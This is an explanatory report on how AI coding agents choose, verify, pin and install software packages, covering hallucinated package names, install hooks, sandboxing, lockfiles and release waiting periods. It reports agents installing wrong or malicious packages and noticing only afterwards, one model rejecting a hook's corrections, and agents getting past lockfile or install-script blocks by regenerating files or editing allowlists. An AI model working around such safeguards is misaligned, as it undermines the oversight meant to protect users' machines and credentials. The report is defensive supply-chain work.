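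In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested how much an existence check misses. They gave 300 Python requests to a small Llama model, passed the ones it failed to a larger model, and checked every package name in the answers. Their system flagged names as invented or suspicious 179 times, and in 90 of those cases the package was on PyPI. They conclude that an existence check alone would have missed half of the invented names.

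The 90 flags probably overstate how often the models were wrong. The system read import lines as well as install commands, and 54 of the flags were for six names, including pil, faiss and tabula, that are the correct import names of well-known packages, so much of that code may have been right. But an agent that turns import lines into install commands could still install the wrong package, because all six names are on PyPI and none is the package developers now use.

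An existence check can also reject a legitimate package. Schipper collected the 34 distinct package names from install commands that agents had proposed on his computer in August 2026. Only one was missing from the registries, and it was a working tool of his own that he had linked locally but not published. An early version of his script also picked up the words "installation", "both" and "binaries" from the agents' prose, and all three passed the check because packages with those names exist. These results come from only one developer's computer.

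### Five questions to ask

A more useful check starts with the task. The agent, or the person supervising it, can work through these questions and stop at the first bad answer:

1. Is this the project the task needs?
2. Does the project's official site or repository name this exact package?
3. How old is the package?
4. Who publishes it?
5. Does a malware database list it?

The last column of the table is an estimate based on how each signal works, because the 2026 test results don't include false-alarm rates for legitimate new packages.

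| Signal | What it catches | How an attacker can get past it | How often it would stop an honest new package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Real but unrelated packages, such as tabula | Copy the description of the library the user wants | Rarely, if its description is clear |
| Official site | Invented names, lookalikes and import names used as package names | Alter the documentation, or build a site for a fake project | Rarely if the project has a site, always if it has none |
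| Age | Recently registered names | Register the name and wait | Always, until the package reaches the minimum age |
| Publisher | New accounts and packages with no repository | Link to someone else's repository, or publish harmless packages first | Often, because a new developer has no record |
| Malware database | Malware that somebody has already reported | Use new malware, or publish a clean first version | Almost never |

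The agent can reject tabula from its description alone. Comparing tabula-py with the task also reveals a problem, because it can't read image-based PDFs, according to its FAQ. If some of the user's tables are scans, the agent needs another library for those. Checking a package's age, publisher or malware record would reveal neither problem.

The agent should find the official site without relying on the registry page, because anyone can put a real project's address there. Even a genuine site can be wrong. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* describes a study of 8,265 files that companies publish on their websites for language models to read. The researchers found that 120 of them named packages or web domains that nobody had registered. They registered a handful, and a machine contacted their server within an hour. An agent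 that relied on the official site would have accepted those packages, but an age check would have flagged them as new.

Checking a package's age and download count appears to have prevented an infection at the software company Softjourn, where staff must check any package an AI recommends. An engineer looked one up, found that its repository was a few days old and had almost no downloads, and didn't install it. Churchill (2026), in *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist*, retells this from a report in The Register and says that an attacker had registered a name the agent invented. The account doesn't name the package, so readers can't confirm the claim about the attacker.

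A minimum age of 30 days would exclude many legitimate projects. PyPI gains more than 900 new projects a day, so about 27,000 would be too new at any time. Most tasks don't need a package that new, so it is reasonable to hold one for a person to review. This limit is on the age of the whole project, unlike a waiting period, which applies to each release.

Download counts can mislead when used in place of age. Ecosyste.ms' *Projects* shows 32,992 downloads of tabula in one month, more than 13 years after its last release, so the package would pass a minimum of 10,000 downloads a month. Comparing tabula's count with that of tabula-py, the PDF library, works better, because Ecosyste.ms' *tabula-py* shows 633,319 downloads in a month.

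Checks on publisher details are easy to automate. Raj and Sahu trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples, on ten features of each package. Two of them, the number of maintainers and the presence of a GitHub link, supplied 82% of its signal. A simple rule that accepted any package with a listed maintainer or a GitHub link did as well. The rule averaged 0.99 on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed names and false alarms, and the classifier averaged 0.98. Requiring both features reduced the rule's score to 0.55, because many real packages lack one of them.

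Those scores probably overstate how well the rule would work against attackers. The test sets contained only 2 to 12 invented names each, and the team didn't test packages whose owners had faked the details, though an attacker can add a GitHub link in seconds. The rule also penalises honest developers. PyPI's public interface supplies almost no information about maintainers, and Raj and Sahu expect their system to treat new packages as suspicious for months. A provenance record is harder to fake than a link, but it only identifies the repository a package came from.

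*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) treats such signals as a reason to look more closely. Its detector estimates the probability that a package was invented or planted, based partly on the package's age, author, summary and number of releases. On 1,734 pieces of code from six models, these details produced ten extra flags for two packages, each with a probability of about 30%. Neither package was in OSV's malware database, and the researchers say both may be legitimate early projects, so automatically blocking packages at that probability could have blocked legitimate work.

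Looking a package up in a malware database is a good final check because these databases rarely flag legitimate packages. This check would have stopped the installs of `unused-imports` that continued for months after OSV listed the package as malware. A package can pass this check and still be malicious if nobody has reported it yet.

All five questions are about the package the agent named. Its transitive dependencies can still be malicious, and Hillah and colleagues say that their check can't detect this. Automatic checks therefore need to cover everything the installer is about to download.

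### Checks the model can skip

The simplest approach is to put these questions in the agent's instructions, but the model may ignore them or apply them too narrowly. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) tested this in June 2026 with nine combinations of a model and a harness, the program that runs the model's commands. They asked each agent to set up projects whose documentation or files contained a bad package name, source or version.

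Without security instructions, the agents avoided blatant misspellings in 268 of 270 runs. When the wrong name differed from the real one mostly in punctuation, they installed it in 53 of 270 runs, 28 of which were Cursor's. Attackers couldn't register most of these names on PyPI, because its similarity rule ignores punctuation, so the practical risk there is lower than the failure rate.

Across all the tests of misspelt names, agents ran an install command for the wrong package 91 times. In 68 of those runs they pointed out the error afterwards, when an attacker's code could already have run.

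The harness mattered as much as the model. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed an untrusted local package source in all 10 runs in Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 in GitHub's Copilot CLI. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the reverse pattern with an external source, which it noticed in none of 10 runs in Claude Code and all 10 in Copilot CLI. A team therefore can't tell from the model alone how safely an agent installs packages. None of the four harnesses automatically checked package names, sources or versions at the time.

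Extra instructions helped only with the problem they described. Bagmar and Saraf gave three OpenAI models increasingly specific warnings about package names and sources. The share of runs in which the models caught a hidden package source rose from 0% to 93%. With the same warnings, the models still installed a version with a known vulnerability every time. Similarly, an instruction to check a package's age might not lead an agent to check its purpose.

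The agent can also have a tool for looking up packages. This gives it current information, but the check still depends on when the model calls the tool and how it interprets the result.

*Slopsquatting*, Park's 2025 study for the security company Trend Micro, compared agents with and without such tools. Park gave 100 web-development tasks to 11 models. He then took the ten tasks that had produced the most invented package names and ran them by hand in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. Claude Code and Codex roughly halved the number of invented names. Cursor, which had three extra tools for live validation, did best but still invented some.

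It's hard to know how much the tools contributed. Cursor chose its own model for each request, so the agents may have differed in their models as well as their tools. Park says Cursor checked each package against a live index, but he describes the three tools as a documentation service, a planning aid and a web search, and doesn't mention a PyPI lookup. One of Cursor's errors was to name an npm plugin as a Python package, which a web search could easily encourage.

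The tasks also supplied many of the invented names. Park had a model write the tasks and told it to ask for the latest libraries, and it sometimes made libraries up. In the five examples printed in the study, 8 of the 11 names that Park counted as missing from PyPI came from the task. The agents should have noticed that these libraries did not exist, but repeating a user's false name is a different error from inventing one. A company that sells security products ran the test, using ten tasks chosen for their difficulty, so the study is better evidence that some errors remain with live tools than that the tools halve the error rate.

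### Checks the model cannot skip

A hook is a program that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as before each command. When the agent proposes an install, the harness passes the command to the hook, which allows or blocks it. If the hook blocks the command, the model receives an explanation and can try again. The model can't skip the hook unless it can edit the hook's settings.

Bagmar and Saraf built a hook for Claude Code that runs before "pip install". It makes seven checks:

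- whether the name closely resembles a popular package
- whether the package exists
- whether its first release is less than 30 days old
- whether the command uses an untrusted source
- whether a requirements file contains a hidden source
- whether the command changes pip's configuration file
- whether OSV lists a vulnerability in the pinned version

The hook caught 10 of the 11 attacks tested. It missed the one in which an error message in the project's code recommended a real but unrelated package, and it would probably miss tabula for the same reason. The models did better on this attack, and all nine combinations refused the package in every run because the install command appeared only in an error message. A hook can handle the fixed lookups while the model or a person judges whether the package suits the task.

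The hook caught 10 of the 11 attacks, but the researchers designed it for those attacks, so it would probably catch a smaller share of new ones. Its name and source checks wrongly flagged 5 of the 1,000 most popular PyPI packages. Those packages are established, so the 0.5% false-positive rate doesn't apply to new packages.

The hook also reads only the install command. If the agent adds a package to the project's manifest and then runs "uv sync", which installs whatever the project lists, the package's name isn't in the command, so the hook can't check it.

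In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) present a hook that also checks changes to manifests. In one demonstration, they told Claude Code to add a nonexistent package without looking it up. Claude Code tried to add it, and YUL blocked the edit. YUL is also meant to make agents use the latest version of a package. It doesn't check who published a package or whether it is malware, so it would accept an attacker's package once the attacker had registered the name.

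Some ways of declaring dependencies are hard for any hook to read. In one run, an agent built its dependency list with Python code, and YUL couldn't interpret the list without running that code. Sharma and colleagues recommend manifest formats that simply list the packages.

A hook can stop a bad edit, but the task may still go unfinished if the model doesn't accept the hook's message. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, running in the open coding agent OpenCode, flagged YUL's corrections as a possible attack in 11 runs, and in two of them it never accepted the correction. Claude Opus 5.5 never flagged them as an attack in Claude Code, which labels the message as coming from a hook and instructs the model to treat it as the user's.

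A package filter sits between the installer and the public registry. Socket Firewall and Aikido Safe Chain, for example, wrap the installer and block packages flagged in a malware database. They protect only the commands that pass through them. A company registry can cover every installer if the network blocks direct access to PyPI and npm. StepSecurity sells one that screens new versions before developers' computers can download them.

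The strictest filter is an allowlist, which permits only packages the company has approved. If the agent invents a package name, the install fails, whether or not an attacker has registered that name. The allowlist also blocks every legitimate new package until somebody approves it, and the approver can still make the tabula mistake.

The harness can also require a person's approval before each install. The model can't skip this step, but people often approve without looking, as the tests of Claude Code's permission prompts showed. Softjourn's engineer had a specific rule to follow and few enough packages to check them properly. A hook can create similar conditions by allowing packages the company already uses and asking a person to approve unfamiliar ones, with the answers to the five questions in the request.

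A security review after installation comes too late to prevent harm. In one of Bagmar and Saraf's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 installed a malicious package in all ten runs. When the user then asked for a quick security review, the model identified the problem every time, but the package's code had already run.

### Limiting what a bad package can do

Some bad packages will pass every check, so the agent should install and run every package where it can do little damage. Park recommends a disposable container or virtual machine that starts from a clean copy for each run. Malware inside it can't easily reach the rest of the computer, and discarding the container or virtual machine removes the malware.

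npm 12 blocks dependencies' install scripts by default, which removes one opportunity for malware to run. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) says the block includes native builds, in which npm compiles part of a package for the user's machine, even if the package has no explicit install script. Legitimate packages that need such a build will therefore stop working until somebody approves them.

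An agent faced with a broken build may try to approve the script by editing npm's list in package.json, so a hook or a person should review any change to that list. Stéphane Robert notes on his blog that the project's own scripts still run under npm 12, which matters when a user asks an agent to set up an unfamiliar repository.

Packages that npm fetches from a Git repository instead of the registry have also been able to run an attacker's code, even when the user has told npm to ignore scripts. GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) explains that such a package could include a settings file that changed which program npm ran as Git. The option "--allow-git=none" refuses these packages, and GitHub planned to make it the default in npm 12.

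Python users can get similar protection by using the option "--only-binary :all:", which makes pip accept only prebuilt packages. This would have happened to stop the tabula mistake, because PyPI offers version 1.0.5 only as source. It would also reject any legitimate package that has no prebuilt version.

None of these settings stops code that runs on import, such as the malware in the August 2026 npm wave. In Bagmar and Saraf's tests, when a program imported the malicious package, it sent out the names of the machine's environment variables, which often hold passwords and access keys. The researchers had asked the agent to import the project to confirm that the setup worked, so the code ran almost immediately.

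Restricting the network limits what such code can send out and what further malware it can download. The agent needs to reach a registry during installation but often needs no network to run the program. Cutting off access after installation is safer than allowing the registry throughout, because npm uses the same address for downloading and publishing packages. Malware that found an npm publishing token could use that address to release infected versions of the developer's own packages.

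The agent therefore shouldn't have that token. By default, the agents that Bagmar and Saraf tested inherited the developer's whole environment, including cloud credentials and keys for other services. A script that reads tables from a PDF needs none of these. If a task needs a credential, the user can supply a temporary one that gives access only to test data.

Running the agent in a container protects the user's machine, but if the agent adds a malicious package to the manifest, the package will still be listed there when the user copies the finished project out. Someone should review every new dependency before the project leaves the container, because the next install may happen on a colleague's computer or a production server that holds real credentials.

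## Choosing a version and pinning it

An agent that has found the right package still has to choose a release. The release determines which known vulnerabilities come with the package and whether it installs. Models choosing from memory typically pick releases from around 2023.

### Versions recalled from memory

In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a test called PinTrace, made up of 1,000 Python questions posted on Stack Overflow between 2020 and 2026. Each model answered every question twice, once when asked to put a version number in a comment beside each import line and once when asked for a requirements.txt file, the usual list of a Python project's dependencies.

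How often the models gave a package's version depended heavily on the format. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave a version for 95.18% of package mentions when it wrote comments, but for only 6.45% when it wrote a requirements file. Across the ten models, the rates ranged from 26.83% to 95.18% for comments and from 6.45% to 59.19% for requirements files.

The team then checked every version against OSV's vulnerability records as of February 2026. When versions were in comments, depending on the model, 36.70% to 55.70% of tasks included at least one version with a known CVE. About two-thirds of the vulnerable versions had a CVE rated high or critical.

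The paper's abstract presents these as rates among the versions that models specified, but they cover all 1,000 tasks, including those where a model gave no version and the researchers filled in the newest release on PyPI. The most common vulnerable version in the results, Django 6.0.1, was almost certainly filled in this way, because it came out in January 2026, after nine of the ten models' knowledge cutoffs. Testing only packages with at least one CVE on record raised the rates further.

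GPT-5.4 shows the effect of a model's own version choices most clearly, because it nearly always specified versions in one format and almost never did in the other. With the versions it chose, 46.2% of its tasks were vulnerable, compared with 28.1% when most versions were the newest release. Old versions therefore seem to account for a good part of the exposure, but installing the newest release would not have removed the rest.

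Wang and colleagues give an example involving cryptography, a popular Python package. A model wrote working code for a task and specified version 41.0.3, which installs without an error but has seven known CVEs. Checking the package's name, age and publisher would not reveal these vulnerabilities, because the package is genuine. To find them, the agent has to look up the exact version in a vulnerability database.

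For 95.11% of the vulnerable versions in PinTrace, every release with the same major version had at least one CVE, so upgrading within that major version would still leave a known vulnerability. Someone replacing cryptography 41.0.3 should therefore expect to move off the 41 series, and may have to change code that calls the package.

The median release that a model chose was 9 to 31 months older than the model's knowledge cutoff. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had the shortest lag and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 the longest. Their median releases came out only a month apart, in July and June 2023, so the difference in lag is almost entirely due to Qwen3.5's much later cutoff. Wang and colleagues suggest that older releases dominate because people have had longer to write about them. A newer model may therefore keep recommending much the same versions.

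For each model, 72% to 91% of the CVEs in its chosen versions were public before its cutoff. Some of these CVEs may still have been missing from the training data, but recency can't explain most of the choices.

Old versions also fail to install, many because they need distutils, a module that Python 3.12 removed from its standard library. On a separate set of programming tasks with automatic tests, 90.77% of DeepSeek V3.2's answers installed and passed a code check under Python 3.10, compared with 34.19% under Python 3.12.

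### Version numbers that do not exist

Models invent version numbers as well as package names. In PinTrace's comment format, 2,757 versions followed a package's usual numbering but matched no release. These were about 10% of all package mentions and roughly 14% of the versions the models supplied. A common example was opencv-python 4.8.0, which omits the fourth number used in real releases, such as 4.8.0.74.

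Sonatype's *From Guesswork to Grounded* reports a higher rate for upgrades. The company asked GPT-5 to recommend new versions for 36,870 packages used in business applications, and 27.76% of the recommended versions did not exist. When the model expressed high confidence, it invented 1.69% of the versions, compared with 47.38% when it expressed low confidence. But it expressed high confidence in fewer than 4% of its answers.

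Sonatype sells a service that supplies agents with version data, and GPT-5 had no registry access in this test. The figure applies to a model answering from memory, which is a poor way to plan upgrades and easy for an agent to avoid.

Sonatype's follow-up, *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale*, found that the best newer models invented only about 6% of versions. These models also recommended keeping the current version about a third of the time, up from 17%. Most of those recommendations were for packages with no known vulnerability, but the most cautious models still left 800 to 900 high or critical vulnerabilities in place.

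An invented version is usually less dangerous than an invented package name, because anyone can register an unused name, but only someone with publishing rights can add a release to an existing package. Installing an invented version usually fails, and the risk comes from how the agent responds to the error.

### Supplying the version from outside

Wang and colleagues tested whether a better prompt would help. They first told the models to avoid versions with known CVEs. They then gave the models a version for each package, which a program had chosen using PyPI and OSV data. The program chose the newest release without a known CVE or, if every release had one, usually the release with the fewest.

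| Model | Tasks with a known CVE, ordinary prompt (%) | With a safety instruction (%) | With versions supplied (%) | Programs passing tests, ordinary prompt (%) | With a safety instruction (%) | With versions supplied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.2 | 44.0 | 10.9 | 48.6 | 46.8 | 46.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.5 | 54.8 | 15.0 | 7.3 | 23.6 | 45.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.7 | 51.9 | 15.8 | 18.2 | 23.6 | 52.2 |
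| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54.0 | 54.6 | 25.0 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 41.3 |

The safety instruction barely changed any model's exposure, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse with it. The instruction also helped some models choose versions that would install. Supplying versions cut exposure for all ten models, to between 10.9% and 27.6% of tasks. The remaining exposure came partly from packages with no clean release and partly from extra packages that the models added.

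PinTrace tested single answers and makes no claim about agents. An agent can get the current version by running an install command without specifying a version. To measure how often agents get the current version, Sharma and colleagues gave 60 tasks to Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in OpenCode, running each three times. Among runs that declared the expected dependency, Opus chose an outdated version in 29% and DeepSeek in 39%.

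None of those outdated choices involved npm or PyPI, although only 61 of the counted runs used those registries. The agents mostly used commands such as "npm install" and "uv add", which look up the newest release. Every run involving GitHub Actions, GitHub's automated build service, used an outdated version. GitHub Actions has no install command, so both agents typed version tags from memory. For one common component, they typed v4 when the newest version was v7.0.1.

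Looking up the available versions doesn't always lead an agent to the newest one. DeepSeek twice consulted an outdated index of Java packages. In another run it found the newest release of a database connector but chose a much older one "for predictability". Sharma and colleagues built a hook that blocks outdated versions. With it, Opus ended on the newest release in 93% of the runs where it had first chosen an old one, and DeepSeek did so in 96%.

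### Agents' updates compared with people's

*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 117,062 dependency changes in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, from real projects. When agents added or updated a dependency, 2.46% of the versions they chose already had a known vulnerability, compared with 1.64% for people.

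A patched release was available for 86.58% of the agents' vulnerable choices. Upgrading to it required a new major version, which may break existing code, in 36.8% of the agents' cases and 12.9% of people's. The agents' 36.8% is much lower than PinTrace's 95%. This is partly because Singla and colleagues looked for the first patched release, while PinTrace looked for one with no CVEs at all.

Agents introduced 924 vulnerable dependencies and fixed 826, a net increase of 98. People introduced 659 and fixed 1,975, a net reduction of 1,316. These totals may exaggerate the difference in skill, because the human sample may contain far more routine maintenance. People's pull requests averaged almost ten dependency changes each, while agents' averaged fewer than two.

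*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) found a smaller gap, with agents' contributions introducing vulnerable dependencies at 1.10 times the human rate per line of dependency declarations, and high-severity ones at 1.15 times. Together, the two studies suggest that agents choose somewhat worse versions than people do, but that the difference is much smaller than PinTrace's answers from memory would imply.

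Agents usually specify a version when they add a dependency. In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Twist and Zhang (2025) found that agents did so for 75.0% of new dependencies. The share was 100% in TypeScript and Go but 46.9% in C#. They also report that only 1.3% of agents' pull requests add a dependency, but this figure may be too low. They counted 2,128 additions, while Singla and colleagues, who covered more languages and used a different method, report figures that imply about 24,000 in the same collection.

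Agents do less well when the task is to repair a vulnerable dependency. *VulnBump* (2026) tested 307 such upgrades with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Giving Claude Code a vulnerability scan and a recommended upgrade raised its pass rate by 17.9 percentage points. Without them, it often kept the vulnerable version, so the build and tests still worked but the vulnerability remained. A team should therefore rescan the project after such a task rather than rely on passing tests.

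### From a range to a locked install

Once somebody has chosen a good version, pinning keeps later installs from silently changing it. Suppose a project uses litellm 1.80.2, and its manifest allows any release from 1.80 up to, but not including, 2. There are five levels of control:

1. **A range** such as "litellm>=1.80,<2" keeps out releases that the developer expects to be incompatible. It also lets in any new release inside the range, including a malicious one published an hour ago.
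2. **An exact pin** such as "litellm==1.80.2" prevents that for litellm itself. Its transitive dependencies can still change from one install to the next.
3. **A lockfile** fixes the transitive dependencies too, so two colleagues who install from it a month apart get the same versions.
4. **Hashes** in the lockfile stop the install if someone has altered a package on a company mirror or during the download.
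5. **A locked install** refuses to depart from the lockfile. "npm ci" stops with an error if the lockfile and manifest disagree, as do "pnpm install --frozen-lockfile" and "uv sync --locked". With pip, "--require-hashes" rejects any package, direct or transitive, that lacks an exact version and a hash.

The fifth level is easy to miss because an ordinary "npm install" also reads the lockfile. But that command updates the lockfile if the manifest has changed, so a lockfile alone doesn't stop an agent from installing a new package or version.

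Pinning does not improve a bad first choice of version, such as cryptography 41.0.3. A pin also blocks fixes until somebody updates it, so a pinned project needs regular vulnerability scans.

An agent can also undo a lockfile's protection while trying to fix an install problem. If it adds a package by editing package.json, "npm ci" will fail because the lockfile no longer matches. The quickest way past the error is to run "npm install", which updates the lockfile. Deleting and regenerating the lockfile, a common remedy for version conflicts, can change dozens of versions at once. The next "npm ci" then succeeds because it checks the packages against the lockfile the agent has just written.

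The agent should be able to propose a new lockfile but not approve it. A hook can block commands that delete or rewrite the file, and a person can review which packages and versions have changed. The team's automated build should then install only the versions listed in the reviewed lockfile. Any lockfile change during a task unrelated to dependencies is a reason to ask the agent why it made the change.

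### Setting a waiting period

A lockfile protects a project between updates. During an update, the installer has to accept new releases, but a waiting period keeps it from accepting the newest ones. Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* illustrates this with the litellm range above. Suppose release 1.80.6 is three weeks old and safe, while 1.80.8 came out yesterday and is malicious. An ordinary update selects 1.80.8, but uv with a one-week wait selects 1.80.6.

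The main installers for JavaScript and Python now all support this. Most of the table comes from the survey in *package managers need to cool down* (2026).

| Tool | Setting | Value | Available since | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| npm | min-release-age | Days | 11.10 | Off |
| pnpm | minimumReleaseAge | Minutes | 10.16 | One day, since version 11 |
| uv | exclude-newer | A date, or a duration such as "1 week" | 0.9.17 for durations | Off |
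| pip | --uploaded-prior-to | A date or a duration | 26.0 for dates, 26.1 for durations | Off |

A fixed cutoff date makes an old install repeatable. A lasting waiting period requires a duration, such as seven days, because the cutoff then moves forward and always excludes recent releases.

npm measures the waiting period in days and pnpm measures it in minutes, so the settings are easy to confuse. A value of 7 means a week in npm but seven minutes in pnpm, where a week is 10,080. GitHub's list of new security defaults in npm 12 doesn't include a waiting period, so npm users have to set one themselves.

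pnpm's one-day default is also weaker than it looks. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, explains that it accepts a younger release when no older one satisfies the request. If the user sets the value explicitly, even to the same one day, pnpm has treated it as strict since version 11.1.3. It then also checks the ages of releases already in the lockfile, which would catch a fresh release that an agent had just added. A setting called trustLockfile turns that check off, so the agent shouldn't be able to change it.

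A wrong setting may produce no warning. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that wrote "default" where Dependabot expected "default-days", and so delayed nothing. In npm, querying "min-release-age" may return nothing even when the setting works, so the University of Cambridge's *use package managers securely* recommends querying "before" instead, which shows the cut-off date in force.

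Semgrep warns that Claude Code's knowledge of these settings is often out of date. JFrog's *ARTIFACTORY* shows that when npm refuses a release for being too new, its error message suggests that the version probably doesn't exist. An agent could conclude that the version was invented and start trying others. The project's instructions should explain the waiting period, and the setting should be stored where the agent can't edit it.

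Update bots have their own waiting periods. Dependabot, GitHub's bot for proposing dependency updates, now waits three days by default. That delay doesn't apply when an agent runs an install command directly, so the installer needs a waiting period too.

### How long to wait

Malicious releases of popular packages are usually removed quickly. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks between 2018 and 2026 in which someone used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases. The median release stayed online for 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait before installing new releases would have kept out 36 of the 41, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40. The remaining release has no known removal time. None of the others stayed online for more than two and a half days, so a three-day wait would also have kept out 40.

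Other reviews also support waiting before installing a new release. The survey of package managers cites William Woodruff's finding that eight of ten attacks had a window of less than a week. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* examined 21 incidents and concluded that waiting could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases. Tassio (2026) combined detection times from GitHub's advisory database with npm download counts and recommends waiting eight days.

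Tanaka and colleagues studied 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot and found that 135 had adopted a waiting period by April 2026. Of the settings with a general delay, 64.3% used seven days.

These reviews include only detected attacks, most of them on packages with many users. Slopsquatted packages may stay in the registry longer, so the separate check on the whole package's age is needed for them.

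pnpm also offers an optional rule that refuses a release with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier one, such as a missing provenance record. It flagged only 17 of the 41 malicious releases, because most of the attacked packages had never published such evidence. It also blocked a genuine security fix for semver, a package with about a billion downloads a week. The one-day wait caught more than twice as many malicious releases, and it needs nothing from the package's maintainers.

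### The case against waiting

A waiting period also delays good releases, including those that fix vulnerabilities. Sharma and colleagues object to it for this reason, and their hook pushes agents to the newest release however recent it is. They cite earlier research in which systems with outdated dependencies were four times as likely to have security issues. But a week is short compared with the lag in PinTrace, and a project that updates weekly with a seven-day wait will stay far more current than one that relies on a model's memory. The hook could keep dependencies current and still enforce the wait by comparing each version with the newest release that has passed the waiting period.

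Known security fixes can also bypass the wait. Dependabot exempts its security updates, and Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the wait when the locked version has a security advisory. With npm, pnpm, uv and pip, users have to make the exception themselves. If maintainers release a fix without an advisory, none of these tools exempts it, because they can't recognise it as a fix.

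Waiting may also work only because other people don't. insanitybit (2025), in *on dependency cooldowns*, accepts that it may help while attackers can assume that their targets update quickly, but doubts that it would if everyone updated slowly. The seriousness of this problem depends on who finds the malware. Automated scanners can examine a release as soon as it appears, without anyone installing it, but users who have already installed a release also find some attacks, as the 13 reports about litellm showed. None of the reviews above separates attacks found by scanners from those found by users, so they can't show how well waiting would work if everyone did it. The problem is distant for now, because waiting is optional in npm and fewer than one in ten of the projects in Tanaka and colleagues' study had adopted it.

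Datadog's *dependency cooldowns* predicts that patient attackers will delay the harmful behaviour until the waiting period has passed. Scanners could still find the code, but only if they have a rule that recognises it. Waiting doesn't help with ordinary programming mistakes either, because they may stay undiscovered for years.

Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues that waiting before installing a release provides time but can't show whether the release is safe. This is true, though Sonatype sells the screening it recommends instead. Waiting has almost no downside and would have stopped nearly all the attacks that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed. A strict wait of three to seven days is a sensible default for an agent, provided urgent fixes can skip it.

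### A rule for urgent patches

A release should skip the waiting period only if a published advisory says that it fixes a vulnerability in the version the project uses, and a person approves that exact release. The agent can do most of the preparation:

1. Find the advisory in a vulnerability database such as OSV. The release notes aren't sufficient, because an attacker can describe a malicious release as an urgent fix.
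2. Look for a fixed release that is already old enough. Some advisories appear well after the fix, and then no exception is necessary.
3. If there isn't one, ask a person to approve an exception for one exact version. If the project never uses the vulnerable part of the package, that person may reasonably decide to wait.
4. Install the approved version and compare the new lockfile with the old one. Any other new release in it must still meet the normal waiting period.
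5. Remove the exception once the release is old enough to pass without it.

An exception to a rule that blocks releases should name a version, because an exception for the whole package also covers whatever an attacker publishes next. In Santos-Grueiro's example, pnpm's rule on evidence of origin blocked axios 0.30.3, a genuine release. Exempting all of axios in response would also have let in the next release in that series, 0.30.4, which an attacker published from the lead maintainer's stolen account.

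## Writing code against a library that has changed

A version pin fixes which release of a library an agent installs, but the agent still has to write calls that work with that release. A library's API (application programming interface), the set of functions it offers and the parameters they take, changes over time, and models often write calls that suit a different release from the one installed. Reading the documentation and running the code both help, but both can miss a function that still runs but now gives a different result.

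### Why models write old calls

The developers of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, have deprecated torch.svd, a function that breaks a matrix into simpler parts. It still works, but they plan to remove it and recommend torch.linalg.svd instead. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* to explain why models keep suggesting old names. Some models were trained before the change. Others were trained on both names, but the old one had been in public code for several years longer.

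Training also mixes code written for many releases into one set of weights without keeping the releases apart. In a 2025 study of models that are now obsolete, Chong Wang and colleagues found that 25% to 38% of the calls the models wrote for eight Python libraries were deprecated. The rate for GPT-3.5 was 37.4%.

Newer models still do worse on functions that have changed. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 29 releases of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. It compared functions that stayed the same in every release with functions that developers had added, removed or altered. The score averages results on four tasks: choosing the right function in real code, supplying its parameters, naming a function from its description and recalling its full parameter list. GPT-5.5 scored 92.3 out of 100 on unchanged functions and 86.1 on changed ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored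 89.3 and 82.4, and the smallest Qwen3.5 model scored 63.3 and 54.7.

This gap remained even in GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6, whose knowledge cutoffs all came after the newest release in the test, and it was larger for newer releases. Cipollone and colleagues attribute this to people having written less code for the newest releases by the time the models were trained, which is similar to the explanation for the old version numbers in PinTrace.

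The models rarely chose a function that existed only in another release. They were more likely to choose the wrong function from the required release or invent one. They confused releases more often in the parameters. When they had to recall the full parameter list of a function whose parameters had changed, typically 6% to 14% of the parameters they gave belonged to another release.

An old call that still works does not prompt the model to look anything up. Cipollone and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 a web-search tool for 16,444 PyTorch tasks, each of which stated the required version, and the model never used the tool.

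### Telling the model which version to use

Putting the library's version number in the prompt had no measurable effect in the main LibEvoBench test. In a smaller PyTorch test with extended reasoning, it raised the accuracy of three models on changed functions by 1.7 to 2.8 percentage points. Adding a description of the function raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. The description mainly helped the models identify which function the task needed, so the gain doesn't show how well they use an explanation of what has changed.

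*Beyond Repository Boundaries* (Le-Anh, Hai and colleagues, 2026) compared giving models the version number with giving them fuller information. It ran the models' code for 316 Python tasks with older and newer versions of 13 libraries. The table gives the percentage of first attempts that passed the tests with the older versions.

| Model | Task only | Version number added | Official documentation added | Installed source code added |
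|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24.7 | 26.5 | 25.3 | 29.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.7 | 28.6 | 30.8 | 33.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 31.5 | 35.3 | 35.6 | 37.7 |

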